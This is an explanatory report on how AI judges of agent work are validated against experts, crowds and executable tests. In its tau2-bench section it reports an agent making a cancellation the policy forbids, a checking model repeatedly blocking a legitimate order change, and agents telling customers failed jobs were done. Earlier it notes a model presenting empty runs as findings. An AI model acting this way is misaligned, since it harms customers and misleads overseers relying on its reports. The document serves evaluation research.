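# Choosing the Ground Truth for AI Judges of Specialist Agent Work: Experts, Crowds and Executable Tests

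## What an AI judge is checked against

AI agents are language models that carry out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, a code editor or a database. They now draft legal documents, answer medical questions, patch software and handle customer requests. They produce far more work than people have time to read, so developers have other language models grade it. These models, called AI judges, score a piece of work, pass or fail it, or pick the better of two. Their grades go into published results and help train later agents. The only way to check these grades is to compare them with verdicts from another source. The verdicts treated as correct in that comparison are called the reference standard.

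In autumn 2026, the research group Epoch AI ran an exercise in which its own staff supplied that standard. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the October round in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks from Epoch's daily work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Epoch graded the results with a rubric, a list of pass-or-fail criteria written in advance. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, count that as failure because Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task if an employee had handed it in. Their standard is close to all-pass grading, which counts a task as done only if the work meets every criterion.

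In one rejected piece, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It presented these empty runs as a key finding about what the models can do. The staff could see the mistake, but a reader who had only the write-up and had never run such an experiment might well have accepted the finding.

In November Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models, again grading by hand. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Using a model to grade would have saved staff time, but AI judges tend to favor their own output. Stronger judges may not help. Jinming Yang and colleagues studied 20 models and found that greater capability does not reduce self-preference and can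 increase it, as described in Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026).

### What the judge receives and returns

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome. The transcript is the complete record, including every tool call and intermediate result. The outcome is the final state of the environment. An agent may end by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. A judge may receive both, one, or just the agent's last message, usually with the original request and sometimes with a rubric.

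The input an AI judge receives affects its accuracy. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, compared six ways of judging agents that operate smartphones. One judge reads a text log of actions and screen contents, another gets the last screenshot and a list of the elements on it, and a simple judge that the researchers built gets 48 screenshots from across the run. Giving the simple judge all 48 screenshots instead of only the last one raised its accuracy by 2.4 to 7.0 percentage points, depending on the underlying model.

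A judge can also appear to detect faults that its input does not contain. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated support desk, took correct runs and planted one fault in each. A scripted oracle labels all 400 runs, and its labels are right by construction because the experimenter planted the faults. Four of the fault types leave the agent's final reply unchanged. A judge that received only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of those runs, depending on the fault. It could not have detected the faults, because its input was identical to the input from the clean runs, which it flagged just as often. Mohammadi recommends subtracting the flag rate on the clean originals from the flag rate on the faulty copies. For faults that broke the outcome, the judge flagged 84% of the faulty copies, which was 39 percentage points above its rate on the clean originals.

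An AI judge can return a score for a single output, a choice between two outputs, or answers to a checklist, according to *When AIs Judge AIs* (Yu, 2025). Yu also surveys judges that are themselves agents and can open files or run code while they grade. In a study Yu cites of 55 software-development tasks, such a judge disagreed with the majority of human graders 0.3% of the time, compared with 31% for a judge that saw only the final output. Some apparent errors of judgment probably occur because the judge can't examine enough of the work.

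### What experts, crowds and programs can observe

Real work rarely comes with a definitive way to check it, so evaluators rely on people or tests. A lawyer reviewing a draft contract can notice that one clause would not hold up, or that another a competent colleague would have included is missing. An expert panel of qualified practitioners is the reference standard best placed to assess this kind of professional adequacy. But experts are expensive and slow, and they disagree with one another, as physicians do over answers to health questions.

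A crowd panel consists of paid raters without verified expertise in the field. They read the contract much as a client would, and can report whether it is clear and whether it seems to answer the request. Both are worth measuring for work that lay people will use directly. But raters who do not know that a clause should be there cannot notice that it is missing, and they may mistake a confident tone for correctness.

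An execution-based check is a program that runs the work or inspects its effects and returns a verdict, such as whether the unit tests pass, the server crashes or the refund appears in the database. It is cheap to run, and in a stable environment it gives the same answer every time. But it covers only the effects its author thought to test, and it can reject good work that arrives in an unexpected form. Anthropic reports that its earlier model Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results. A researcher found that the grader was rejecting "96.12" because it required "96.124991…", and that some tasks were ambiguous or impossible to reproduce exactly. After repairs, and with a less constrained setup for the agent, the model scored 95%.

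Agent work is harder to check against any of these references than a single answer is. A run can last for hundreds of steps, an early mistake can affect everything after it, and a human grader has to read the whole run to find where it went wrong. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a study of agents that operate a desktop computer, points out that such runs depend on the path taken, while the usual check inspects only the final state. An agent that deletes a file and later restores it ends in the same state as one that never touched it, though the deletion may still matter, depending on the file.

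Agents also reach acceptable results that nobody planned for. Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task because it found a loophole in the airline's policy, which Anthropic considers a better solution for the customer than the expected one. Anthropic generally advises grading what the agent produced rather than the steps it took, since checking for an exact sequence of steps marks valid alternatives as failures. But a check on the finished product can easily miss side effects. Neither method is right for every task, and evaluators who choose one are also choosing which of these errors to tolerate.

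### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of a judge is percent agreement, the share of items on which its verdict matches the reference standard. This measure can mislead badly when most of the work is good. If 90 of 100 runs pass under the reference standard, a judge that passes every run without reading it will have 90% agreement.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce. Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, give the formula:

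$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected if both raters kept their overall pass rates but gave verdicts independently. The lazy judge passes 100% of runs and the reference passes 90%, so they would agree on a pass with probability 1.0 × 0.9 and on a fail with probability 0 × 0.1. $P_e$ is therefore 0.9, the same as $P_o$, so kappa is 0.

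Another judge, which does read the work, catches eight of the ten bad runs and wrongly rejects eight of the 90 good ones.

| Measure | Passes everything | Reads the work |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.56 |
| False positive rate | 100% (10 of 10) | 20% (2 of 10) |
| False negative rate | 0% (0 of 90) | 9% (8 of 90) |
| Macro F1 | 0.47 | 0.78 |

A false positive is work that the judge accepts but the reference labels bad, and the false positive rate is the share of bad work that the judge accepts. A false negative is work that the judge rejects but the reference labels good, and the false negative rate is the share of good work that the judge rejects. Macro F1 is based on precision (the share of runs given a verdict that deserved it) and recall (the share of runs deserving a verdict that received it). F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is low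 if either is low. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for "pass" and "fail", so a judge that passes everything scores zero on the "fail" half.

Kappa also depends on the mix of good and bad work in the test set. If the second judge had the same error rates on a test set that was half good and half bad, its kappa would rise from 0.56 to 0.71. Kappas from two test sets are therefore hard to compare unless the pass rates are known too.

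*AgentLTL* (2026) compared an AI judge with the framework's own check of whether an agent's answer is grounded in what its tools returned, over 1,917 runs. The two agreed 77.6% of the time, with a kappa of 0.09. The check accepted 20.9% of answers and the judge 6.4%, so a lazy judge that rejected every answer would have agreed with the check 79.1% of the time, slightly more often than the real one. The published rates imply that both accepted the same answer in only about 2.5% of runs, so most of the answers the judge accepted had failed the check. These rates do not support the paper's explanation of the gap, which is that the judge treats the check as necessary but not sufficient.

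When grades are scores rather than verdicts, many studies report correlation instead. Correlation shows whether the judge ranks work as people do, but not whether it is consistently too generous or too harsh. Han and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a judge that always scores 0.3 points below the human raters on a scale from 0 to 1. Its correlation with them is 0.95, but its kappa is only 0.45. That gap in scores might be harmless when ranking two agents, but not when deciding whether a piece of work is fit to use.

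### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistently raters, or repeated runs of a judge, give the same verdict. Validity is how well the verdict measures the quality it is meant to measure. A judge can be perfectly reliable without being valid, for example if it gives every piece of work the same verdict.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, turn the distinction into two measurements by editing a text and checking whether the judge's verdict changes. When an edit changes only the wording, the verdict should stay the same, and the judge's invariance, $S$, is the share of cases in which it does. When an edit changes what is being judged, the verdict should change, and the sensitivity, $R$, is the share of cases in which it does. A judge that always gives the same verdict has $S = 1$ and $R = 0$. Neither number limits the other, so a judge can pass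 every consistency test and still be insensitive to what matters.

They tested this on scientific claims that go beyond their evidence, with human annotators deciding which edits should change the verdict. Across seven judges, set to comparable levels of invariance, $S$ was 0.945 and $R$ was 0.319, meaning the judges kept their verdicts after nearly all the harmless edits but missed about two thirds of the harmful ones. They were better at detecting that a claim now covered more cases (a method that helps "in all basins" where the evidence came from one) than that it had become more emphatic. The figures may not carry over to contracts or code, because this is one narrow kind of judgment, but the test would.

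Agreement between judges does not establish validity either. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) found that two small judge models correlated at 0.531 with each other but at only 0.275 and 0.340 with human ratings, and both scored work higher than the humans did. Judges can also share a mistake because of faulty instructions. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a judge that was meant to find false assertions in a system of cooperating agents. Its instructions had it flag any statement incompatible with the facts, so an agent that reported a teammate's error was marked as making an error itself. Three capable judges made the same mistake. Because the error was systematic, meaning that it depended on a feature of the work, it biased the comparison between setups, whereas random error would only have made the comparison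 less precise.

### Why human agreement is the usual bar

If two qualified people, working separately, agree with a kappa of 0.80, it makes little sense to demand 0.95 from an AI judge. A judge that reaches 0.80 with each of them disagrees with them about as often as they disagree with each other, and nobody can say which of the three is wrong. Han and colleagues apply this reasoning to 54 judge models. Three human annotators scored 1,994 answers against a written correct answer, with an average kappa of 0.801 between pairs of them. Of the 54 models, 23 agreed with the annotators to a degree within the normal human range, and four agreed with the annotators more than the annotators agreed with one another. Han and colleagues leave open whether those four are better graders or cruder ones. The task was also easy compared with judging agent work, because the annotators and models were given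 the correct answer.

To compare a judge with the level of agreement between humans, an evaluator needs at least two people to grade the same items. *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of personalized phone assistants, checked its judge on 100 runs and reports 95.7% agreement and a kappa of 0.89. But its two annotators each graded a different 50 runs, so there is no human-to-human figure to compare these numbers with. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) had three experts label the same 100 runs without seeing the judge's verdicts, and gave them exactly the information the judge had. This makes the comparison of judgment fair, but the experts also miss whatever the judge's input leaves out.

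Comparing a judge with human annotators requires care even when the data exist. In the smartphone study by Wang and colleagues, pairs of graduate-student annotators agreed on 88.4% of labels, and the best judge matched 90.9% of the final labels. These figures don't show that the judge outperforms people, because the annotators set the final labels by discussing their disagreements and agreeing on one verdict. If those discussions usually upheld the majority, the average annotator matched about 94% of the final labels, partly because the annotator's own vote helped decide them. The judge would then be slightly behind the average annotator.

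*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) objects that validating a judge by its agreement with human ratings assumes those ratings are valid, which often nobody has checked. Raters can agree because they share a shortcut. Chen and colleagues found that a predictor using only surface features, such as length and formatting, could reproduce 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a well-known set of paired chatbot answers. A judge could therefore agree fairly well with such votes without assessing the content.

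### From verdicts to training data

The same verdicts that rank agents also train them. When a judge picks the better of two outputs, developers can use the pair for preference training, which makes a model more likely to produce work like the winner. They can train on the pairs directly or through a second model that learns to predict such choices. When a judge or an execution-based check passes or fails a finished run, developers can use the verdict as a reward, so the agent learns to repeat whatever earned a pass. A judge or check used this way is called a verifier. Wang and colleagues trained phone agents with different judges as verifiers, and the more accurate judges produced better agents. Depending on the underlying model, some judges rejected too much good work and others accepted too much bad work. An agent meets these errors thousands of times in training, and if a feature of the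 work reliably earns undeserved passes, the agent can learn to produce that feature.

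## Crowdworkers and experts rating the same work

Measuring how much the choice of panel matters requires separate expert and crowdworker ratings of the same items. SummEval, a public data set from 2021, provides these for summaries of 100 news articles, each summarized by the same 16 automatic systems. Three experts in summarization research and five crowdworkers scored each of the 1,600 summaries from 1 to 5 on four criteria: coherence (whether the sentences build on one another), consistency (whether the article supports every claim), fluency (whether the sentences are well formed), and relevance (whether the summary keeps the important content).

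Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, used the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an open-weight model, to judge the same summaries and compared its scores with each panel's average. Its scores correlated 0.43–0.61 with the experts' and 0.03–0.07 with the crowd's. A developer with only the expert ratings would probably consider this judge usable, while one with only the crowd ratings would reject it.

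| Criterion | Judge and experts | Judge and crowd | Experts and crowd | One crowdworker and the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| Consistency | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.61 |

The crowdworkers agreed with one another, which people clicking at random don't do, so carelessness doesn't explain the gap. A weak judge doesn't explain it either, because the experts' average predicted the crowd's ratings no better than the judge did. Narayanan also ran six sizes of the same model, the largest 64 times the size of the smallest. As size increased, average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while correlation with the crowd stayed between 0.02 and 0.05. The larger models predicted the expert ratings better, but those ratings contain almost no information about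 the crowd's.

All six judges came from one model family. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, tested two others, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, on the same summaries. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 at chance level, like kappa, and falls when two raters use the scale differently. On coherence and relevance, the judges' agreement with the experts was 0.47–0.56, while the crowd's was 0.02 and 0.06. Fluency was the exception, with both judges and the crowd below zero. The experts' median fluency score was a perfect 5 for 86% of the summaries, and the judges' scores were much harsher. This may be partly because the judges' instructions penalized capitalization errors, and SummEval's text is all lower case.

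### What each panel responded to

Narayanan next measured how much of the variation in each set of ratings depends on which system wrote the summary. The share was 18–34% for the experts, depending on the criterion, and 32–45% for the judge. For the crowd it was about 1%, which is what shuffling the ratings at random would produce. The crowd's ratings therefore can't be used to distinguish the 16 summarization systems that SummEval is meant to compare.

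The source article explained 11–16% of the variation in the crowd's ratings, compared with about 6% expected by chance. Narayanan concludes that crowdworkers responded to properties that all 16 summaries of an article share. The story's topic might be one of them. But around 83% of the variation in the crowd's averages is signal that the crowdworkers share (calculated below), and article and system together explain at most 17%. Most of what the crowdworkers agreed on must therefore be specific to individual summaries, and it has not been identified.

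Summary length and a halo effect both look unlikely to explain the crowd's ratings. Length correlated with the ratings at less than 0.09 on every criterion. In a halo effect, raters form one overall impression and repeat it for each criterion, and Haldar and colleagues did find that the crowd's four scores moved together far more than the experts' did. But the crowd's overall score correlated only 0.07 with the experts' overall score, so even if the crowdworkers were rating a general impression, the experts didn't share it.

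### Reliability and the correlation ceiling

Researchers who worry about noisy ratings usually begin with the reliability of a single rater, $R_1$, which is the correlation between two raters from the same panel. Averaging several raters cancels some of their individual quirks. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability of the average of $k$ raters:

$$R_k = \frac{k R_1}{1 + (k-1) R_1}$$

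For the crowd's coherence ratings, $R_1$ is 0.493. With five raters, $R_5 = 2.465 / 2.972 = 0.829$, which is high by the usual standards.

Noise also limits how well any judge can score. Suppose a panel's average rating $X$ is a true score $T$ plus random error. A perfect judge would output $T$ exactly, and *Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements* (2026) derives its correlation with $X$:

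$$\rho(X,T) = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(T)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)}} = \sqrt{R_k}$$

The last step holds because reliability is the share of the variance in $X$ that comes from $T$. *Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) proposes using this ceiling to distinguish a weak model from noisy data. A judge that scores 0.60 against a ceiling of 0.65 has little room to improve.

For the crowd's coherence ratings the ceiling is $\sqrt{0.829} = 0.911$, slightly above the expert panel's 0.890, because the crowd has more raters. By this test the crowd is a good target. The judge's correlation with the crowd's ratings was 0.030, or 0.033 after dividing by the ceiling, a common correction for noise. Hiring 50 crowdworkers instead of five would raise the ceiling to 0.99 but leave the correlation at about 0.03.

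The problem doesn't show up in either number because both formulas define the true score as the one the panel would converge on with unlimited raters. If the raters consistently rate something other than the quality of the summary, that still counts as the true score, so the high reliability doesn't show that the ratings are valid.

Narayanan suggests an easy check before validating a judge, which is whether the panel's ratings distinguish the things the benchmark is supposed to compare. The crowd panel would have failed this check. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because the 16 systems' summaries differ a lot in length and a panel that simply rewarded length would pass easily. Most data sets can't be used to compare panels, because their creators used a single pool of raters or merged everyone's ratings into one score. Of 13 resources Narayanan audited, only SummEval supports the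 comparison for individual items.

The result is limited because it comes from one data set, and news summaries aren't specialist work. The panels also worked under different rules. The experts rated in two rounds, and in the second, which served to correct the first, they could see one another's earlier scores. Their agreement rose from 0.41 to 0.71 on Krippendorff's alpha. The crowdworkers rated once, without seeing anyone else's scores, and reached 0.49, so they agreed with one another more than the experts did in their first round. Some of the difference between the panels may come from the experts' second round, and the data don't establish which panel was right. As Narayanan notes, a 2021 study of machine translation also found that professional translators ranked systems quite differently from crowdworkers. Those translators used a different rating method too.

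### Dietitians, psychologists and lay readers

Specialist advice is harder for lay raters to judge because they may not see the errors. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) ran an early study of this, *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*. They wrote 25 questions in dietetics and 25 in mental health, and collected one answer to each from GPT-4o and one from the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. Ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists chose the better answer in each pair, and the one that did better on two specific aspects, such as accuracy or clarity. GPT-4 judged the same pairs, once with a plain prompt and once with an instruction to act as an expert in the field. In a follow-up, ten lay people per field made only the overall choice.

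| Agreement on the better answer | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Experts and judge, plain prompt | 64% | 60% |
| Experts and judge, expert persona | 68% | 64% |
| Experts with one another | 75% | 72% |
| Lay raters and judge, plain prompt | 80% | 80% |
| Lay raters and judge, expert persona | 76% | 76% |

The paper's headline figures, 68% and 64%, are for the judge with the expert persona, compared with 50% expected by chance. Both figures are still seven or eight points below the experts' agreement with one another.

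The written explanations show some of what the judge missed. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it told the reader what condition they probably had, based on a couple of vague symptoms. Dietitians objected to false statements about carbohydrates and to a casual treatment of the ketogenic diet for someone with diabetes. The judge's explanations often left out such problems and repeated details from the answer it preferred. The judge also tended to treat more detailed answers as clearer, whereas the psychologists worried that too much information would overwhelm a client. On questions about clarity in mental health, the expert persona cut agreement from 70% to 40%.

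The study is small, and the gap between 80% and 64% is four pairs out of 25. Szymanski and colleagues report a highly significant difference between lay and expert agreement, but ten people voted on the same 25 pairs, so the votes are not independent and their significance test overstates the certainty.

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of published studies, found 13 that report raw agreement between AI judges and experts. Agreement ranged from 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%. These figures depend heavily on how the researchers combine the experts' verdicts. One judge in the review agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time, but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time.

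How often experts agree with one another matters just as much. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), a judge and a panel with graduate training compared pairs of AI-written computer science reports. The judge agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, the same figure as in dietetics, but the experts agreed with one another only 58% of the time. These figures are rough because there were only ten pairs. Still, 68% is respectable compared with 58%, but it falls short where experts agree with one another 75% of the time.

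Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *More than a Judge*, describe a judge of software bug reports that they had earlier compared with six testing experts. The experts agreed only moderately with one another, but the judge agreed closely with their average, at 0.70–0.97 on a weighted form of kappa. Averaging reduces individual noise, as the Spearman–Brown formula predicts, so a judge can agree much more closely with a panel's average than with any one member. Crowdworkers wrote the bug reports but didn't rate them, so the study can't show how a lay panel would have compared.

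A judge can also identify the best system while ranking the others poorly. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), judges and medical specialists generally agreed on which AI model was best. Over the full ranking, the two judges closest to the specialists had average correlations with them of only 0.47 and 0.27. A ranking pooled from several judges did worse, with a correlation of −0.07.

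### Do judges inherit lay preferences?

Szymanski and colleagues suggest that the judge sided with lay people because of its training. Most people who supply the judgments for preference training are not specialists. The judge's 80% agreement with lay raters fits this explanation.

The same result could have other explanations. GPT-4 and a lay reader might miss the same error because neither has a dietitian's knowledge. Or both might usually prefer GPT-4o's answer for different reasons, which would produce high agreement because there were only two models to choose between. Neither explanation requires preference training. The study did not test the role of preference training directly, either by comparing the same model before and after such training or by tuning it on experts' choices to see whether its verdicts move toward theirs.

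Research in law offers some support. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) asked language models questions that earlier researchers had put to both lay people and legal professionals. Most models gave answers closer to those of the lay people. However, the models were answering legal questions rather than grading legal work, and a model with lay intuitions about the law could still grade a brief well if it had a good rubric.

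Two later studies of emotional support point the other way. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) had experts, crowdworkers and models rate 200 conversations on 21 measures, such as whether a reply dismissed the other person's feelings. The median weighted kappa was 0.58 between experts, 0.60 between experts and the LLM judge, and 0.33 between experts and crowdworkers. The published figures imply about 0.30 between crowdworkers and the judge. In 48% of the conversations that experts marked as dismissive, at least one crowdworker read the reply as validating or understanding.

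Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, compared ratings of chatbot replies to distressed Reddit posts. Raters looked for comfort, attempts to reframe the situation, and endorsement, meaning agreement with the user's account of what happened and who was to blame. Two AI judges agreed more closely with the average of two clinically trained raters (weighted kappas of 0.63–0.72) than with the average of about three lay raters (0.30–0.42).

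Noise explains part of that gap. On endorsement, the reliability of a single lay rater was 0.08. By the Spearman–Brown formula, three such raters have a joint reliability of 0.21, which limits agreement with them to about 0.45. The judges' agreement with them was 0.34–0.40, nearly as high as the noise allowed. For the two clinical raters, who also found endorsement hard to rate, the same calculation gives a limit of about 0.76, and the judges' agreement with them was 0.63–0.65. These figures give little reason to think the judges were closer to the clinical view of endorsement than to the lay one. The calculation is rough because weighted kappa is not quite a correlation and the 0.08 is uncertain. The lay raters were more consistent on comfort and reframing, where noise explains much less of the gap.

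Nearly all chat models, including these judges, get preference training, so it can't by itself push every judge toward lay opinion. The form of the question may matter more. Szymanski and colleagues compared the judge with lay raters only on which answer was better overall, while the two later studies asked about specific behaviors. A judge may rely on general taste unless it is given expert criteria. The expert persona in dietetics and mental health fits this idea, since adding that one instruction moved the judge four points toward the experts and four points away from the lay raters. The aspect questions give mixed support. On most of them, the judge agreed with the experts less often than on the overall question in dietetics, but more often in mental health. The later studies also used newer models, and none of the three separates the effect of the question from that of the model.

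### Where a crowd panel is the right reference

Lay readers are the right people to ask whether a patient can follow a discharge letter or a customer finds a reply rude, because an expert can only guess. In Kumar and colleagues' study, some of the people who had received the support rated how understood or cared for they felt. The crowd's ratings matched these better than the experts' did on six of nine measures, with a median kappa of 0.33 compared with 0.11. The researchers caution that both groups may have rated generously out of politeness, which would make them look more alike than they were.

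A crowd can also show whether people read a rubric the same way a judge does. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI assistants leave users in control, for instance by asking clarifying questions or declining to make major life decisions for them. In its validation study, 468 crowdworkers rated 900 responses, with about five ratings per response, using materials close to the judge's own. The judge, OpenAI's o3, agreed with the crowd's average at an alpha of 0.58, while individual crowdworkers agreed with the average of the others at 0.32.

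This result shows that the judge and the crowd were rating much the same thing, but it doesn't make o3 a better rater than a person. One person's ratings contain quirks and lapses of attention, so a judge that consistently applies one standard can be closer to the average without understanding the task any better. In SummEval the pattern was reversed, with single crowdworkers at about 0.62 and the judge at 0.04. Sturgeon and colleagues don't treat the crowd as ground truth, and when they read through the disagreements they tended to side with the judge. They suspect that the crowdworkers lacked knowledge or time.

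The case against using crowdworkers is strongest when raters need training to notice a fault. In the study by Chi and colleagues, the majority vote of lay raters identified only 60% of the endorsements of the user's version of events that both clinically trained raters had marked, even though the researchers had explained what to look for. The lay raters also gave nearly identical helpfulness scores to replies written in the style of a friend and of a therapist, although the friend-style replies endorsed the user's version more often and offered fewer other ways to see it.

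Legal content poses the same difficulty. *Law at Your Fingertips* (2026) interviewed people in China who look for legal information on video platforms. Most of those without legal training said they had never noticed a problem with the quality of that information. The videos came from human creators, but a lay panel grading an AI-drafted contract would face the same difficulty.

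## Customer-service agents graded by database state, transcript and human reviewers

Whether a customer-service agent was right to cancel a booking depends on the company's rules and the customer's records, which a reader of the conversation may not see. The public benchmark tau2-bench simulates this kind of work. An agent talks to a customer played by another language model, follows a written policy, and uses tools to read and change a database of bookings or orders. Each task's answer key includes the correct final state of the database, so researchers can compare an execution-based check with an AI judge on the same runs.

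*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) did this for 2,160 runs. Two agent models, GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, each attempted 50 airline tasks and 40 retail tasks three times in each of four setups. In three of the setups, another model checked the agent's database changes before they went through.

### A forbidden cancellation

In one airline run, a customer asks the agent to cancel a reservation that the policy doesn't allow it to cancel. The agent should refuse, but it calls the cancellation tool without establishing that any of the conditions for cancelling are met. The call succeeds because the booking system doesn't enforce the cancellation rules. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) points out that the policy document warns agents about this twice. The database records the cancellation, and the conversation ends politely.

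The benchmark's own check compares the final database with the answer key, finds a change that shouldn't be there, and fails the run. The AI judge passes the run after reading the transcript, in which a customer asks for a cancellation and gets one. Im also applied a simple rule that compares whether the task called for a write (a change to the database) with whether the agent made one. Here the agent made a write that the task didn't call for, so the rule reports a forbidden write.

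### What each evaluator could see

The benchmark's check, called the state check below, uses the full answer key but doesn't examine how the agent reached the final state. The judge, GPT-4.1 mini, gets the customer's instructions and the transcript, including the tool calls, but neither the policy nor the answer key. Its input therefore included the cancellation but not the rule against it. A second version of the judge also gets the policy. The write rule uses one fact from the answer key and one from the log. It doesn't check whether a write was correct, so an agent that cancels the wrong reservation passes as long as the task called for some write.

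Two annotators, Im and a colleague who had no part in designing the study, labelled 120 of the runs to provide the human reference. They judged separately whether the agent handled the request correctly (which can mean refusing it), whether it complied with the policy, and whether it was right to change the database or leave it alone. They had the policy, the transcript and the tool results, but not the answer key or any evaluator's verdict.

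Their kappa was 0.69 on handling the request, 0.48 on the write decision and 0.32 on policy. They met to clarify the policy question, agreed to judge compliance by the final state, and relabelled all 120 runs separately, but kappa on policy barely changed, at 0.31. They then settled the remaining disagreements, 80 of the 360 labels, by discussion. The policy labels are therefore a weak reference. Labelling every run compliant would match 69% of them, and none of the four evaluators did better.

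### What the judges missed

The judge gave the same verdict on 98.2% of runs when asked twice, but agreed with the state check on only 56.2%. It passed 96% of all runs, and two calls that passed runs at random at about that rate would agree with each other roughly 90% of the time. Even a judge that passed everything would agree with the state check on 53.4% of runs. Calculated from Im's counts, kappa between the judge and the state check is about 0.07. When the two disagreed, the judge was almost always more lenient, passing 929 of the 1,007 runs that the state check failed and failing only 17 of the 1,153 that the check passed.

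The human labels suggest that the judge was usually the one that was wrong. The table compares each evaluator's verdicts with the annotators' on whether the agent handled the request correctly. The percentages are weighted to represent all 2,160 runs, and the error rates are calculated from Im's published figures. The last column shows how many forbidden writes each evaluator passed, out of 11 that the annotators also considered wrong.

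| Evaluator | Agreement | False positive rate | False negative rate | Forbidden writes passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State check | 82% | 16% | 20% | 0 |
| Write rule | 77% | 50% | 3% | 0 |
| Judge | 58% | 92% | 3% | 11 |
| Judge with policy | 62% | 88% | 0% | 11 |
| Stronger judge | 74% | 30% | 23% | 6 |
| Stronger judge with policy | 58% | 0% | 74% | 0 |
| Passing everything | 57% | 100% | 0% | 11 |

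Even with full transcripts, the judge passed 10 of the 11 forbidden writes, and it passed all 11 when it also had the policy. Missing information, such as evidence lost when the main experiment shortened long transcripts, therefore can't fully explain the judge's errors. To catch the cancellation, the judge had to connect an action in the transcript with a condition in the policy, and notice that the agent had never established that the condition was met. GPT-4.1 did little better than its smaller version, passing nine without the policy and ten with it.

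GPT-5.6 Sol, a reasoning model and the stronger judge in the table, passed six of the forbidden writes without the policy and none with it. But with the policy it also rejected 40 of the 55 runs that the annotators had approved on all three questions. Im concludes that the policy made the judge stricter but no better at telling good runs from bad ones. However, some of the 40 rejections may have been for real faults that the annotators' standard did not cover. The annotators had agreed to judge compliance by the final state, while a judge reading the whole policy may also reject a run for skipping a required step.

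The model that checked writes before they went through also depended on what it was shown. Without that model, agents made forbidden writes in 19.3% of airline runs and 0.8% of retail runs, and adding it did not significantly reduce such writes. In one retail run, it rejected a legitimate change to an order five times, mostly on the grounds that nothing confirmed the order was still pending. The order's status began at character 950 of a tool result, but the checking model received only the first 800. The customer never got the change. The state check failed the run, but the judge read another polite conversation and passed it.

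### How much the 11 cases can show

With only 11 cases, the judge's true rate of passing such writes could be as low as about 72% even if it passed all of them. For the stronger judge, which passed six, the 95% interval runs from 23% to 83%. These intervals are too narrow if several of the cases come from the same task. Im also chose the 120 runs partly by how the evaluators disagreed, so the raw counts aren't estimates for all runs. The full set has no human labels, but it shows a similar pattern. The state check and the write rule both failed about 23% of all runs, and the judge passed 88% of those.

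The write rule was certain to catch all 11 cases, because a run counted as one of them only if the answer key called for no write and the agent made one, which is what the rule tests. Its perfect score is therefore not evidence in its favor. A fairer test is the 53 runs in which the annotators considered the write decision wrong for any reason. The rule caught 24 of these, the state check 40, and the stronger judge without the policy 34. In most of the runs the rule missed, the task called for a write, but the agent made the wrong one or made it at the wrong time.

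A deployed service has no answer key. Im suggests that companies specify in advance whether each type of request should lead to a database write. That wouldn't work for cancellations, because the policy allows only some of them, depending on the booking. A company would need a program that looks up the facts of each case. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* tested such a program on the airline tasks. The program blocked none of the 49 correct writes in the answer key, but it lacked a rule against paying for flight changes with a travel certificate.

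Im's comparison would also be fairer if the judge got part of the answer key. In *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose*, Chong, Abichandani and colleagues (2026) build a judge like this, which checks the transcript against a list of things the agent should have done in that task. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) tested how much such information helps, using 9,876 tau2-bench runs by newer agents, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. In 616 of the 1,730 failed runs, the agent told the customer the job was done.

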